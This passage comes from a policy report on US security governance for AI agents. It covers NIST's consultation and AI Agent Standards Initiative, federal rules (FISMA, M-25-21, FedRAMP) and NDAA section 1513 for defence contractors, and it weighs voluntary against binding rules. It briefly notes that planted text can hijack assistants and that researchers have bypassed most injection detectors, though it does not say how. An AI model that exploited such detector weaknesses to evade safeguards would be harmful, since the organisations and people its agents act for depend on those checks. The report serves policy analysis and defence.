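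What counts as a security incident is a more consequential question. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. He means only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent had permission to delete email. The federal definition of an incident centres on events "without lawful authority", so it arguably misses this one. Microsoft also argued that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA on uninstructed actions fill some of this gap, though the timing alone does not show that the comments led to them.

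Anthropic would like NIST to focus on definitions and model tests. It is wary of standards for product features such as permission requests, which vary by product and change quickly. This position is in some tension with Anthropic's argument, in the same letter, that the damage from a successful injection depends on the software around the model and the environment it runs in. If that argument is right, a buyer who sees only a standard test of the model learns little about what a hijacked agent could do in their office. Anthropic does ask NIST to describe secure default settings for tool developers, which would help such a buyer more.

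### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, launched a wider programme in February 2026, while the consultation was still open. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims for agents: that people adopt them with confidence, that they act securely for their users, and that they work with one another. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three parts. NIST supports industry-led technical standards, partly by writing voluntary guidelines. It works with the developers of open protocols, which let agents and tools from different companies communicate, while the National Science Foundation funds work on their security. It also does its own research on agent identity and security testing. The programme invited comments on a paper about identity and authorisation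 until 2 April and planned listening sessions for particular sectors.

The results so far are mostly preparatory. Riggs and colleagues' summary came out in May. NIST staff began a series of articles on agents' identities in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The November draft of the attack taxonomy, which includes an index of attacks on agents, is also preparatory. As of early December 2026, the initiative does not appear to have produced a finished guideline on agent security. OWASP had published its list for agents before NIST asked its questions. A volunteer project can move faster because it doesn't need to satisfy several agencies or write something that an auditor can apply.

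### Who must follow what

Federal agencies have the least choice about following the guidance. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems and requires agencies to follow NIST's mandatory standards. One of these, FIPS 200, directs them to the catalogue of controls in SP 800-53. An agency that runs an assistant to answer passport questions must therefore select controls from the catalogue, while an online shop may ignore it. National security systems have separate rules, which NSA helps to oversee.

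White House memoranda add duties specific to AI. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and make sure people can intervene. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. An assistant that helps decide who receives disability benefits would probably qualify, but one that gives out opening hours would not. M-25-22, issued the same month, covers AI purchases and puts some of these duties into supplier contracts. Neither memorandum sets a maximum attack success rate.

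A company that sells a cloud service to agencies generally needs authorisation through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), whose traditional requirements are selected from SP 800-53. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritising conversational assistants for federal workers. An authorised assistant has passed a review of general security, such as access controls and encryption, but authorisation doesn't show how often planted text can hijack the assistant.

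Military suppliers face the most specific new requirements. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the Pentagon must put the framework into its purchasing regulations and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme that checks contractors' security. The framework would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must also weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

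The act became law on 18 December 2025, but section 1513 changes a contractor's duties only once its contracts include the framework. Other sections apply to the Pentagon itself. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* describes a security policy for the department's AI, due within 180 days (by mid-June 2026). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a framework for assessing AI models, due by June 2027, which must include testing procedures and security requirements.

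A contractor that accepts security terms and ignores them risks losing the contract and being sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Justice Department reached settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to understand and meet them. The firm expects the new AI requirements to lead to similar cases.

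| Who | Source of the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | FISMA and NIST's mandatory standards | Controls selected from SP 800-53 |
| Federal agencies using high-impact AI | M-25-21 | Testing, assessment, monitoring and human oversight |
| Cloud suppliers to agencies | FedRAMP | Authorisation before agencies use the service |
| Defence contractors | Section 1513, through future contract terms | The Pentagon's AI security framework, once it is in force |
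| Other private companies | Their own contracts, and the courts | Whatever they have agreed to, and reasonable care |

Private companies outside these markets face indirect pressure. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to be used in insurers' criteria and government purchasing. If the building firm's customers sued it over the leaked invoices, their lawyers could ask why the assistant was able to email strangers when NIST, the NCSC and OWASP had all recommended narrow permissions. The advice would not decide the case, but the firm would need a good reason for not following it.

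Following the guidance voluntarily can also help protect a company in court. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including SP 800-53 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

Most of the support for voluntary guidance in the consultation came from trade associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, CTIA, BSA, TechNet and ACT. The Frontier Model Forum also welcomed NIST's plan for voluntary guidelines. Anthropic made the most detailed case, arguing that developers are still trying out very different kinds of agent and that detailed rules could lock in one design before anyone knows which is the most secure. Results on injection detectors support this argument. A rule written in 2024 might well have required every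 assistant to have a detector, and researchers have since bypassed most of the detectors they tested.

The economic arguments are more mixed. The Consumer Technology Association pointed to $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030, but that forecast does not show how much revenue a security rule would cost. ACT, which represents app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies. That warning also applies to voluntary guidance if customers and insurers start requiring it.

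Congress has already chosen binding rules for military suppliers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, told NIST that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with deeper problems of security and trustworthiness. On this view, security requirements could help the market grow.

Anthropic's letter contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic argues that market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies and regulated industries demand guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. But it also acknowledges that the makers of tools for agents currently gain most by releasing products fast and connecting them to as much as possible, and that they have no shared baseline for what is secure enough. A large bank can refuse to buy until it sees test results, but the building firm lacks that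 bargaining power. The case for binding rules is strongest for people like the customers named in the firm's invoices, who never chose the assistant.

A rule that requires a particular filter could remain in force after attackers have learned to get past the filter. A duty to keep logs, report serious incidents or limit what an agent can spend would not depend on how attackers word their prompts, though even a spending limit can be hard to set for an agent that does many kinds of work. The Pentagon will have to decide what to require when it writes its framework. If it specifies particular filters, contractors may have to keep certifying them after they stop being effective.
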